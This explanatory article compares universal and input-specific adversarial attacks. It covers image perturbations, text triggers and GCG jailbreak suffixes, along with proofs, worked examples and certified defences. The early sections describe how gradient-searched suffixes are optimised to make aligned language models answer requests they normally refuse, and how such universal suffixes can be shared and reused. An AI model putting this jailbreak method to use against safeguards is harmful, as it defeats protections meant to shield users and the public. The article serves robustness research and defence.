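# The Tradeoff Between Universality and Attack Strength in Adversarial Perturbations and Suffixes

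## What universal attacks are and what "weaker" means

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer, or an answer that its developer trained it to withhold. Some attacks are tailored to a single input, while a universal attack uses one precomputed change on many inputs. Researchers generally expect universal attacks to be weaker than tailored ones, because the same change has to work on inputs that may have little in common. The literature uses "weaker" in more than one sense, and the size of the difference depends on which sense is used.

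### Adversarial examples in pictures and in text

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a label such as "panda". An adversarial example is a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets a different label. Researchers demonstrated this weakness in spam filters as early as 2004, according to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later found the same weakness in deep neural networks and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

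The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted every pixel value of a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and the label given by GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier, changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). They chose the direction of each shift using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's error grows as each pixel value rises. They raised the values with a positive rate and lowered those with a negative one.

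Computing that gradient requires the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An attack computed with full access to the target's weights is a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs to the target and read its outputs.

Words can't be shifted by small amounts such as 0.007, so an attacker instead adds tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads as input. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request unchanged and appended a suffix of 20 tokens to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Their search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a placeholder suffix. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist promising replacements for each token in the suffix, tries a random batch of them, and keeps the one that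 most raises the probability of a reply that begins "Sure, here is" and then restates the request. A model that has begun a reply this way tends to continue with it. A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each tries 256,000 suffixes. The final suffix usually looks like gibberish.

### Universal perturbations and universal suffixes

The attacks described so far are input-specific, meaning that the attacker repeats the whole calculation for each new picture or request. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern of changes meant to make the model err on most pictures, and a universal suffix is one fixed string of tokens meant to work on many requests.

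The usual definition for images comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who also ran the first experiments. Write k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x, and v for the perturbation. Then v is universal if it meets two conditions:

1. ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for pictures x drawn at random from some distribution, such as natural photographs.

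The first condition limits the size of the change to ξ (xi), the attacker's budget. In the second, δ is the largest share of pictures on which the attack may fail. With δ = 0.2, the label must change on at least 80% of pictures. The probability on the left is the fooling rate. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so a picture whose label changes counts as fooled even if the classifier was wrong about it before the attack.

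The lp norm ‖v‖ₚ measures the size of a vector v. It is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is ordinary length. The l-infinity norm is the limit as p goes to infinity, and it equals the largest absolute entry. For example, if the pixel values of a four-pixel picture shift by 3, −4, 0 and 0, the l2 norm of the shift is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the l-infinity norm is 4. If all four values shift by 2.5 instead, the l2 norm is still 5, but the l-infinity norm is only 2.5.

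An l2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels, while an l-infinity budget caps the change to each pixel but lets the attacker reach that cap everywhere. The two budgets are not interchangeable, since in a picture of 10,000 values, a shift of 10 in every value has an l-infinity norm of 10 and an l2 norm of 1,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ to 2,000 for the l2 norm and 10 for l-infinity. Their pictures had average norms of about 50,000 and 250, so each budget was about 4% of the corresponding average norm.

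For text, the budget is normally the length of the added text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that would make a film-review classifier call any positive review negative when placed before it. The classifier's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 46% with one added word, 29.1% with three and 13% with ten. Longer triggers work better but are easier to notice.

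Neither condition sets a threshold for calling an attack "universal". Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, point out that the success rate has no natural cutoff, and treat universality as a matter of degree. They compute a perturbation on a base set of K pictures. With K = 1 it is an ordinary input-specific attack, and it becomes universal as K grows. They also restrict the base set to one class of pictures, such as dogs, to make a perturbation that is universal only over that class.

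How an attacker found an attack doesn't determine how widely it works. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) computed 1,200 GCG suffixes for a small open model, each for a single harmful instruction, and tested them on 741 instructions. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest succeeded on 20% to 60%.

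### Many inputs or many models

"Universal" can also suggest an attack that works on every model, which is a separate property. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) uses "universal" for inputs and "transferability" for models, which is clearer. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one the attacker used to compute it.

An attack can work across inputs without working across models, and vice versa. The adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues were input-specific, yet a fairly large share of them also fooled networks with different settings or different training data. A suffix could also work on nearly every request to one model and fail on the next. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a perturbation "doubly universal" when it carries over to both new pictures and new networks. Zou and colleagues also had to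 aim for each property separately, adding up the loss over several requests to get a suffix that works on many requests, and over several models to get one that works on many models. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending language models against transfer, tests suffixes across prompts in a separate experiment, which it labels cross-prompt universality.

Even universality over inputs holds only for some range of inputs, so a claim that an attack is universal is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the model. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question about a document by giving a probability for each possible answer. One suffix, found on scientific papers with a question about computer science, also worked on news texts with a question about sport. Other suffixes mostly failed outside the dataset they were found on.

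### Three senses of "weaker"

Suppose that input-specific perturbations change the label of 90% of pictures at a budget of 2, while the best universal perturbation changes 30% at that budget and needs a budget of 10 to reach 90%. One researcher may report that the universal attack succeeds a third as often, and another that it needs five times the budget. Both are describing the same two curves of success against budget, but they can leave very different impressions. Where a curve is nearly flat, a few percentage points of success may correspond to a large difference in budget.

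The universality gap is the difference between the best input-specific attacks and the best universal one, measured either in success at equal budget or in budget at equal success. Park and colleagues describe universality as a constraint that requires the attacker to use the same v for every x and changes nothing else. An attacker without this constraint could still use the universal perturbation, so with the same budget and goal, the best input-specific attacks can't do worse than the best universal one. Experiments compare the attacks that researchers found, which may not be the best possible, so a universal attack can outperform input-specific ones in practice.

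The gap also depends on what counts as success. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, but studies differ in the goal and in who judges it, so a difference between two studies' rates may partly reflect how each judged success. Park and colleagues count the pictures that receive a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker, which is harder than causing any change of label. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) defines the rate as one minus the classifier's accuracy on perturbed pictures, which also counts mistakes the classifier would have made without the attack. For language models, Zou and colleagues accept any reply that makes a reasonable attempt at the request, which can require a human to judge. Ben-Tov and colleagues use a trained classifier to grade each reply from 0 to 1 and count grades of at least 0.65 as successes.

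The third sense of "weaker" is that the attack takes more computation to find. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their perturbation v by going through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current v fails on a picture, they compute the smallest extra push that would change the label, add it to v, and shrink the sum if it exceeds the budget. They make several passes until the fooling rate is high enough. An input-specific attack needs one such calculation for its one picture, while a single pass over the 10,000 pictures in their main experiment can need 10,000. Ben-Tov and colleagues also describe optimizing a suffix over many requests at once as computationally intensive.

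This third sense is independent of the other two. A perturbation that takes a lot of computation to find can still be small and highly successful, so it is clearer to use "budget" only for the size of the change and to refer to computation separately.

### Why an attacker might accept a weaker attack

The computation a universal attack needs is manageable because it happens before the attacker sees the input. Guesmi and colleagues divide an attacker's work into an offline part, done before the attacker sees the input, and an online part, done for each input afterward. A purely input-specific attack does all its work online, while a universal attack computes its perturbation offline. Adding the finished perturbation to a new picture then takes one addition per pixel value, with no gradient and no query to the model.

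Over n inputs, the average computation per input is the offline computation divided by n, plus the online computation for each input. To find a universal suffix for attacking Jev, Liu and colleagues scored up to 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, which takes up to 50,000 queries to the model. Their input-specific search used up to 2,000 queries for every document. If both searches run to their limits, they use the same number of queries at 25 documents, and the universal suffix needs no more queries for each further document. At the price they give for attacks on emails, about ten cents per 2,000 queries, the universal search costs around $2.50.

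In this case the universal suffixes were more successful, reversing 43% of the model's correct and confident decisions on new documents over nine datasets, compared with 32% for the input-specific search. The input-specific searches were still finding new successes when they reached their limit of 2,000 queries, so the result is better evidence of what an attacker can find with a given number of queries than of which attacks exist.

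Sometimes an attacker has no time to compute a perturbation for a specific input. Guesmi and colleagues consider an attacker who hears the beginning of a spoken command to a voice assistant and wants to interfere before it ends. The best input-specific methods refine a perturbation over many steps and may finish too late, while a universal perturbation is ready in advance. Guesmi and colleagues also state the usual expectation that universal attacks succeed less often because they are more general.

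Wallace and colleagues add that universal triggers matter because more people can use them. Someone using a trigger needs no access to the target model when using it and no skill in computing attacks, because somebody else can find the trigger and share it. If the trigger also transfers between models, the person who finds it can work on a different model and doesn't need the target's weights. An attack with a modest success rate may do more harm if many people use it than a near-perfect one that each user has to compute anew.

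Two questions remain. The first is how to measure the tradeoff, since a fair comparison has to account for the budget, the goal, the judge and the amount of computation together. The second is whether doing more work offline to save work online resembles the time-memory tradeoffs of cryptanalysis, which date back to Martin Hellman's 1980 method of storing precomputed results to shorten the search for each new key.

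## What can be proved about the tradeoff

A short proof shows that, for any model, the best universal attack can't outperform the best input-specific attacks with the same budget and goal. The gap in success rate is harder to determine, and the known answers depend on the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the model's predicted label changes.

### The basic inequality

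Let S be the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as all perturbations with norm at most ξ, or all suffixes of 20 tokens. Write g(x, v) = 1 if change v succeeds on input x, and 0 if it fails. The proof takes three steps:

1. For every input x and every v in S, g(x, v) ≤ max_u g(x, u), where u ranges over S. This holds because v is itself one of the changes in S.
2. Averaging over the inputs preserves the inequality. With E for the average, E[ g(x, v) ] ≤ E[ max_u g(x, u) ].
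3. The right-hand side doesn't depend on v, so the inequality also holds for the best v: max_v E[ g(x, v) ] ≤ E[ max_u g(x, u) ].

The left-hand side is now the success rate of the best universal attack, and the right-hand side is the success rate of the best input-specific attacks. Suppose there are three pictures, A, B and C, and two allowed changes. The first change fools the model on A and B, and the second fools it only on C. An attacker who can choose a change for each picture succeeds on all three, but one who must use the same change on every picture succeeds on at most two. The two sides are equal if a single change works on every input on which any allowed change works.

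The proof uses no property of images, norms or neural networks, so it covers suffixes too. It also works if g is a probability of success, as with a language model whose replies vary, or the size of the model's error. If a universal perturbation reaches 80% success at some budget, the best input-specific perturbations reach at least 80% at that budget, so they never need a larger budget to match it.

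However, the inequality applies only to the best attacks that exist, and a search can easily miss them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, and the GCG run described earlier tries 256,000 of them. So experiments in which universal suffixes beat input-specific ones don't contradict the inequality. If an input-specific search succeeds on 30% of requests and one universal suffix of the same length succeeds on 40%, the best input-specific suffixes must succeed on at least 40%, so the search missed some of them.

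The inequality also applies only when the two attacks share the same inputs, allowed changes, goal and judge. It doesn't apply, for example, if the universal suffix has 40 tokens and the tailored ones have 20. Unlike lower bounds in cryptanalysis, it doesn't set a minimum on how much computation either attacker needs.

A bound in the other direction exists but is rarely useful. If S contains N changes, the best single change succeeds at least 1/N as often as choosing the best change for each input, because every tailored success comes from one of those N changes. This guarantees the universal attacker at least half the tailored success rate when there are two changes, but practically nothing when there are 10⁹⁰ suffixes. A more informative bound has to take the model and the inputs into account.

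### Two worked examples

The following two cases illustrate the tradeoff and are simple enough to solve exactly. All sizes are l2 norms, and an input that lands on the boundary counts as flipped.

**Example (a)** has two classes on opposite sides of a flat boundary, with half of the inputs on each side, all at distance 1 from the boundary. An input-specific attacker can flip every input by pushing it straight toward the boundary with a change of size 1. A universal perturbation moves every input by the same amount in the same direction. If it moves one class toward the boundary, it moves the other away, so it flips at most half of the inputs, however large it is. The universality gap is therefore 50 percentage points at every budget from 1 upward, and the gap in the budget needed for 90% success is infinite.

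Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, point out this limit for two-class linear classifiers. The limit loosens as the number of classes grows. A linear classifier with L classes picks the class with the highest score, and adding a fixed v to the input changes each class's score by the same amount for every input. The class whose score rises most keeps all of its inputs. If the classes are equally common, a universal perturbation can therefore fool at most 1 − 1/L of the inputs, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. Results for two-class classifiers can make universal attacks look weaker than they are on datasets with many classes.

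**Example (b). Many inputs with boundaries in different directions.** Take k inputs, each at distance m from a flat piece of boundary. Let nᵢ be the normal for input i, the vector of length 1 that points from the input straight at the boundary. A perturbation v flips input i if v·nᵢ ≥ m. Suppose every pair of normals has the same cosine ρ, so that ρ = 1 means they all point the same way and ρ = 0 means they are perpendicular to each other.

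Adding up the k conditions gives v·(n₁ + … + nₖ) ≥ km. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so v must have length at least km divided by the length of the sum of the normals. The squared length of that sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ, since each of the k normals contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ. This gives

‖v‖ ≥ m · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ).

A perturbation of this length along the sum of the normals meets all k conditions, so this length is the minimum. An input-specific attacker needs a perturbation of only length m for each input.

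| Number of inputs k | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | m | m |
| 100 | 10m | 7.09m | 3.03m |
| 10,000 | 100m | 9.95m | 3.16m |
| no limit | grows as √k | 10m | 3.16m |

The size of the universal perturbation grows as √k when the normals are perpendicular, but levels off at m/√ρ when they have any positive cosine ρ. A cosine of 0.01 is hard to tell from zero for any single pair of inputs. Compared with perpendicular normals, it reduces the required size by less than a third for 100 inputs, but by 90% for 10,000. A very small positive cosine can therefore determine whether a small universal perturbation exists for a large dataset.

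In the same example, the size of the gap depends heavily on whether it is measured by success rate or by budget. If the normals are perpendicular, flipping j of the k inputs takes a perturbation of length m√j. With 100 inputs and a budget of m, the universal attacker flips one input and the input-specific attacker flips all 100, a gap of 99 percentage points. To flip all 100, the universal attacker needs a budget of 10m, which is 10 times the input-specific attacker's. Settling for 80 inputs lowers the universal attacker's budget only to 8.94m.

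Example (a) is the extreme case of the formula. With k = 2 and ρ = −1, the denominator is zero, so no perturbation is large enough.

### Flat and curved decision boundaries

Real networks have curved boundaries and too many inputs to list all the normals. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that small universal perturbations exist under two simplified models of the boundary. In both, r(x) is the shortest perturbation that changes the label of x, and they scale the problem so that r(x) has length 1 for every input. r(x) points toward the nearest point on the boundary, as the normals do in example (b).

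The flat model assumes that the boundary near each input lies no further away than a flat surface perpendicular to r(x) would. It also assumes that the vectors r(x) for different inputs lie mostly in one shared subspace of D dimensions, where D is much smaller than the number of pixel values. If at least a fraction a of the length of each r(x) lies in that subspace, then some vector v exists with

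‖v‖ ≤ √(eD) / (δa), where e ≈ 2.718,

such that either v or −v changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs.

The proof picks a random vector of this length in the subspace. For any given input, the vector or its negative crosses the flat surface with probability at least 1 − δ. On average, a random vector therefore works on at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs, so some vector v must work on at least that share. The bound grows as √D, just as the exact answer in example (b) grows as √k when the k normals are perpendicular and so span k dimensions.

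This theorem for the flat model allows the attacker to choose between v and −v for each input, so it is about attacks that are almost universal. The choice depends on one bit of information about the input, which is enough to overcome the obstacle in example (a), where v flips one class and −v flips the other.

For a linear classifier with L classes, the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, so the bound is small compared with the size of random noise needed to change the classifier's output, which grows as the square root of the number of pixel values. For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the normals also fall roughly into a subspace, but its dimension is typically larger than the number of classes. The bound is then too large to explain the small universal perturbations found in experiments.

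Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' second model adds curvature to the decision boundary. An input at distance 1 from a flat boundary never reaches it by moving parallel to it, but if the boundary curves around the input, moving sideways reaches it after some distance. They call this positive curvature and write κ for its strength. If the boundaries near most inputs curve inward along the same sideways direction, a single step in that direction crosses all of them, even if their normals are unrelated.

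The theorem assumes a subspace of D dimensions in which, for almost every input, at least a share 1 − β of directions have curvature κ or more. Some universal perturbation v then changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the inputs, with

‖v‖ ≤ √( 2 ln(2/δ) / D ) / κ + 1/√κ.

Here v is one fixed vector, with no choice of sign. A larger D lowers the bound in this model but raises it in the flat model. For D = 100, δ = 0.1 and κ = 0.25, the curved model guarantees a universal perturbation about 3 times as long as an input-specific one. With the same D and δ, and with the normals entirely inside the subspace, the flat model guarantees only one that is about 165 times as long as an input-specific one.

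Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the curved model on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. From 100 training pictures they computed the directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 new pictures, the boundary also curved inward along these directions on average, as long as only a few directions were kept. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions made the network misclassify nearly 85% of new pictures. Random noise must be five times as large to make it misclassify most of them. Their earlier algorithm performs comparably but needs at least 2,000 training pictures. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse, as one would expect if curvature matters more than shared normals.

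The experiment is good evidence that shared curvature makes universal perturbations possible, but it doesn't verify the theorem's assumption, which concerns almost every input rather than an average. When the boundary has the right shape, the theorems give an upper bound on the budget that a universal attack needs, and hence on the gap between universal and input-specific attacks. They don't prove that a universal attack must need a larger budget than an input-specific one when the boundary lacks that shape.

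### Attacks confined to a few dimensions

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, object that the curvature condition refers to the boundary point nearest each input, which is hard to find for a real network. Their bounds use gradients, which are easy to compute. They also study a family of attacks that includes both ends of the tradeoff.

In their setup, the attacker may choose a separate perturbation for each input, but all of them must lie in one fixed subspace V. If V is the whole input space, this is an ordinary input-specific attack. As V shrinks, the perturbations for different inputs have to resemble each other more. The basic inequality applies here too, because enlarging V only adds options, so the best success rate can't fall.

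Dohmatob and colleagues call the one-dimensional case a universal perturbation. This is looser than requiring one fixed vector, because the perturbation's size and sign can vary between inputs within a one-dimensional subspace. They also consider two-label classifiers and attack only the inputs with one of the labels. In example (a) this removes the obstacle, since a single vector flips every input in one class. A success rate near 100% in their setting could mean 50% over a balanced dataset.

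Dohmatob and colleagues consider a classifier that computes a number f(x) and assigns one of two labels depending on whether f(x) is positive. The margin, f(x) divided by the length of its gradient, estimates how far x is from the boundary. A subspace V is useful to the attacker only if the gradients have a substantial component in it. They call V viable with parameters α and δ if, for at least a share 1 − δ of the attacked inputs, the gradient's component in V is at least α times as long as the full gradient.

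They then prove that an attacker confined to V, with budget ε, succeeds on at least the following share of inputs:

(share of inputs with margin at most αε/2) − δ − γ.

This requires three assumptions. The gradient must change by at most L per unit of distance, and its length must be at least β for all but a fraction γ of the inputs. The budget ε must also be at most αβ/L, because beyond that distance the gradient at the starting point may no longer point toward the boundary.

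They also prove an upper bound for convex f, whose graph never lies above the line segment between any two of its points. If no input has more than a fraction α of its gradient in V, the attacker succeeds on at most the share of inputs with margin αε or less. When the alignment is α for every input and both theorems apply, an attacker confined to V therefore needs a budget between 1/α and 2/α times the margin. In example (b), the best universal perturbation has a cosine of √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k) with each normal, and the required budget is exactly the margin divided by this cosine.

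For a subspace of k dimensions chosen at random from d, the alignment α is about √(k/d). ImageNet photographs have about 150,000 values, so 1,500 random dimensions give an alignment of about 0.1 and raise the budget roughly tenfold. This helps explain an observation that Dohmatob and colleagues start from, that the black-box attack SimBA succeeds with a probability above 98.6% while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of an ImageNet picture.

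An attacker who knows the gradients can choose a better subspace. Let s be the average share of the gradients' squared length that lies in V. By the theorem, V is viable for any α below √s, with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²). If s = 0.9, at least 87% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in V. Earlier researchers built universal perturbations from the directions most shared by the gradients of many inputs, without a proof that this should work. The theorem gives a condition under which it does. In tests on simulated data and on handwritten zeros and eights, the measured success rates were above the predicted lower bounds.

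Their last result does not depend on gradients. Suppose the inputs with one label fill a bounded region evenly. In high dimensions, almost all the volume of such a region is near its surface, so moving the whole region a short distance in one direction carries most of its points outside. For a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, adding any fixed vector of length ε moves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−dε²/8) of the points outside.

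CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. In a unit ball of that dimension, adding a fixed vector of length 0.1 moves at least 97.9% of the points outside. An input-specific attacker can move 97.9% of them outside with changes of at most 0.00125, because most points lie very near the surface. The universal perturbation with this guarantee is 80 times as long. A universal perturbation can therefore be small compared with the inputs and still be far larger than the input-specific ones.

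This theorem assumes that inputs fill a region evenly. Real photographs don't, which limits what the theorem implies for image classifiers. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that the density of inputs only needs to stay above some minimum throughout the region, but natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures and may not meet that condition either.

### Training against shared perturbations

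The basic inequality also matters to defenders. Certified training trains a network so that a separate program, called a verifier, can prove for many inputs that no perturbation within a given budget changes the network's answer. Most certified training defends against input-specific attacks. If an attacker can only use universal perturbations, this is more protection than the defender needs, and it lowers standard accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

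*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced CITRUS, the first certified training method for universal perturbations. Ordinary robust training finds the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on each input, and minimizes the average of those losses. Training against universal perturbations minimizes the worst average loss that a single perturbation can cause across all inputs. By the basic inequality, the second quantity is never larger than the first, but it is harder to compute because the defender can't work on one input at a time.

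To get between the two, Xu and Singh define a k-common perturbation as one that makes the network err on at least k inputs. Every 3-common perturbation is also 2-common, and every 2-common perturbation is also 1-common, so the sets shrink as k grows. Let ℰ(k) be the average over inputs of the worst loss that any k-common perturbation causes. If the worst universal perturbation makes the network err on K inputs, then

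worst universal loss ≤ ℰ(K) ≤ ℰ(K − 1) ≤ … ≤ ℰ(1).

The first inequality holds because the worst universal perturbation is K-common, so for each input the worst K-common perturbation does at least as much damage. The others hold because lowering k allows more perturbations. Ordinary certified training minimizes something close to the last term, ℰ(1).

In the earlier example with pictures A, B and C, the loss is 1 when a change fools a picture and 0 otherwise. The change that fools A and B is 2-common, and the one that fools only C is 1-common. The worst universal loss is 2/3, ℰ(2) is also 2/3, and ℰ(1) is 1. A defender who minimized ℰ(1) would work to protect picture C, although this does nothing against the worst universal perturbation.

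The tightest bound is ℰ(K), but finding K is impractical, so Xu and Singh use k = 2. Even the set of 2-common perturbations takes a lot of computation to find. They prove that, for each picture, the defender can replace this set with the perturbations that fool at least one of the other pictures in the same training batch. In each batch of five pictures, CITRUS computes an input-specific perturbation for every picture, then trains the model on each picture against the four perturbations made for the others.

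For each of these four, CITRUS draws a small box around the perturbed picture and computes, for every value in the network, an interval containing all the results the box can produce. The loss penalizes the network if these intervals allow a wrong label. The small boxes don't cover every perturbation within the budget, so the training loss only approximates the bound, and the guarantee comes from the verifier that checks the finished network.

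The results below are from Xu and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Certified universal accuracy is the accuracy the verifier can prove under the worst shared perturbation, averaged over sets of five images. SABR and TAPS are earlier certified training methods against input-specific attacks.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Certified universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
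| SABR | 52.38% | 41.57% |
| TAPS | 52.82% | 40.90% |
| CITRUS | 63.12% | 39.88% |
| CITRUS, with each picture's own perturbation added | 50.24% | 40.06% |
| Universal adversarial training, by class | 94.91% | 1.51% |

CITRUS had 10.3 percentage points more standard accuracy than the best earlier method and 1.69 points less certified universal accuracy. When Xu and Singh added each image's own perturbation back into training, standard accuracy dropped by almost 13 points and certified universal accuracy hardly changed. This is the clearest evidence that the loss of standard accuracy comes from defending against input-specific attacks, since the two versions of CITRUS are otherwise the same. Across five combinations of dataset and budget, CITRUS had the highest standard accuracy in all five and the highest certified universal accuracy in three. On CIFAR-10 it took four to five times as long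 to train as SABR.

The last row is a method without certification, which trains the network on universal perturbations that it finds along the way. Its certified accuracy of 1.51% means that the verifier could prove very little about the network, not that universal attacks fool it 98% of the time. The network may resist the attacks that researchers can actually find. Xu and Singh's introduction compares the 1.51% with 35.62% for CITRUS, but their results list 35.62% as the standard accuracy of CITRUS on TinyImageNet, a different dataset. The figure to compare with 1.51% is 39.88%.

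Using sets of five makes the certified figures conservative, because the worst perturbation may differ between sets, while a universal perturbation must be the same for the whole dataset. Xu and Singh prove that the average over small sets can't exceed the true worst-case accuracy over the whole dataset. With one image per set, the measure becomes ordinary certified accuracy against input-specific attacks.

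### Bounding both success rates on one network

A verifier can also bound the success of both kinds of attack on a network that someone else trained. To do this, it has to consider pictures together, because two pictures may each have a perturbation that fools the network but have none in common, and a verifier that checks them separately can't prove that no common one exists.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, built a verifier called RACoon that considers several pictures together. For each picture i, it computes a linear function of the perturbation that never exceeds the network's margin for the correct label. Write aᵢ for the value of this function with no perturbation and Lᵢ for its slope. If weights λᵢ exist that are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy

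Σ λᵢaᵢ − ε · ‖Σ λᵢLᵢ‖₁ ≥ 0,

then no perturbation with l-infinity norm up to ε fools the network on all of these pictures. The subscript 1 stands for the sum of absolute values. When the slopes point in different directions, they partly cancel in the weighted sum, and the perturbation has less effect on the pictures as a group than on any one of them.

This test reproduces the results of both worked examples. In example (a), the slopes for two inputs on opposite sides cancel completely, so the test succeeds at any ε. For l2 budgets, the l2 norm replaces the sum of absolute values. With equal weights, the test in example (b) then succeeds up to a length of exactly m·√(k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

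RACoon searches for good weights and adjusts the linear functions to suit the whole group of pictures. It then solves an optimization problem to bound how many of the pictures a shared perturbation can fool at once. Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with a verifier that checks each picture alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 3/255 and sets of ten pictures, that verifier proved an accuracy of 46%, and RACoon proved 71% under a universal perturbation. Over 14 combinations of network and budget, the difference ranged from 6 to 25 percentage points.

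These differences are between upper limits on how often attacks succeed, so they don't measure universality gaps. The first figure means that input-specific attacks make the network err on at most 54% of pictures, and the second means that universal ones do so on at most 29%. The true rates could be equal. Part of the difference comes from RACoon's tighter linear functions, which would help even with a single picture. An earlier verifier used the same linear functions as the separate checks and added only the condition that all pictures share one perturbation. It proved an upper limit of 50%, an improvement of 4 points instead of 25.

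Proving that a gap exists requires a lower limit on the success of input-specific attacks, which an actual attack provides, and an upper limit on the success of universal ones, which a verifier provides. If somebody found input-specific perturbations that made this network err on 45% of the same pictures, the gap would be at least 45 − 29 = 16 percentage points, because 29% is the upper limit for universal perturbations. The largest possible gap is the upper limit for input-specific attacks, 54%, minus the success rate of an actual universal attack. If somebody found a universal perturbation that worked on 20% of the pictures, the gap could be at most 54 − 20 = 34 points.

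Tighter verifiers would narrow this range. *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, 2024) added a technique called branch and bound. Most units in these networks output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. A linear function can only approximate such a unit, but if the verifier treats the negative and positive cases separately, the unit is exactly linear in each. Each split doubles the number of cases, so the verifier can split only some of the units.

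Universal perturbations make this harder because the pictures share the same computing time. If a verifier has time for 10,000 cases and splits four pictures jointly, each picture can be split into only about 10 cases, because the cases multiply. If it splits them separately, each picture gets 2,500 cases, but the verifier no longer tightens its bounds for all four together in each case. Suresh and colleagues run both versions and combine the results. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the technique as underexplored for problems that involve several runs of a network. It proposes splitting on the difference between the same unit's values in two runs, though for a different kind of robustness.

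Model size is the main obstacle to applying these methods to current models. Banerjee and Singh note that RACoon, like other verifiers of its type, doesn't scale to networks trained on ImageNet. Its certificates also cover only perturbations with a bounded norm, which a suffix doesn't have. For universal suffixes on large language models, the basic inequality still holds, but the size of the gap has to be measured by experiment.

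## Experiments on image classifiers

On the most frequently attacked classifiers, a universal perturbation seems to need to be roughly 15 to 40 times as large as a typical input-specific one. At the size limits researchers usually choose, however, the best universal perturbations fool almost as many images as input-specific ones do, because those limits are large enough for either kind of attack to succeed nearly every time.

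### How the 2016 algorithm works

The algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds a universal perturbation from many input-specific ones. It computes these with *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an attack designed to find the smallest perturbation, in l2 norm, that changes an image's label.

A classifier gives every label a score and picks the highest. DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival label by dividing the current label's lead over that rival by the rate at which the lead shrinks in the steepest direction. If the lead over one rival is 10 and shrinks by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary is about 2 units away. If the lead over a second rival is 6 and shrinks by 2 per unit, the boundary is about 3 units away, so the first rival is the easier target even though its score is lower.

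DeepFool estimates the boundaries between labels and moves the picture to the nearest one. Real boundaries curve, so it repeats the calculation from the new position until the label changes. It also lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the picture crosses the boundary. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on two networks in which most pictures took fewer than four rounds. DeepFool may miss the smallest change that would alter the label, because at each step it moves toward the boundary it estimates to be nearest.

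The universal algorithm starts from v = 0 and goes through a set X of images until the fooling rate on X reaches its target. Whenever v fails to fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm runs DeepFool on the perturbed image and adds the resulting change to v. If v then exceeds the budget ξ, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the budget. For an l2 budget, this shortens v without changing its direction. For an l-infinity budget, it clips each value of v to the range from −ξ to ξ.

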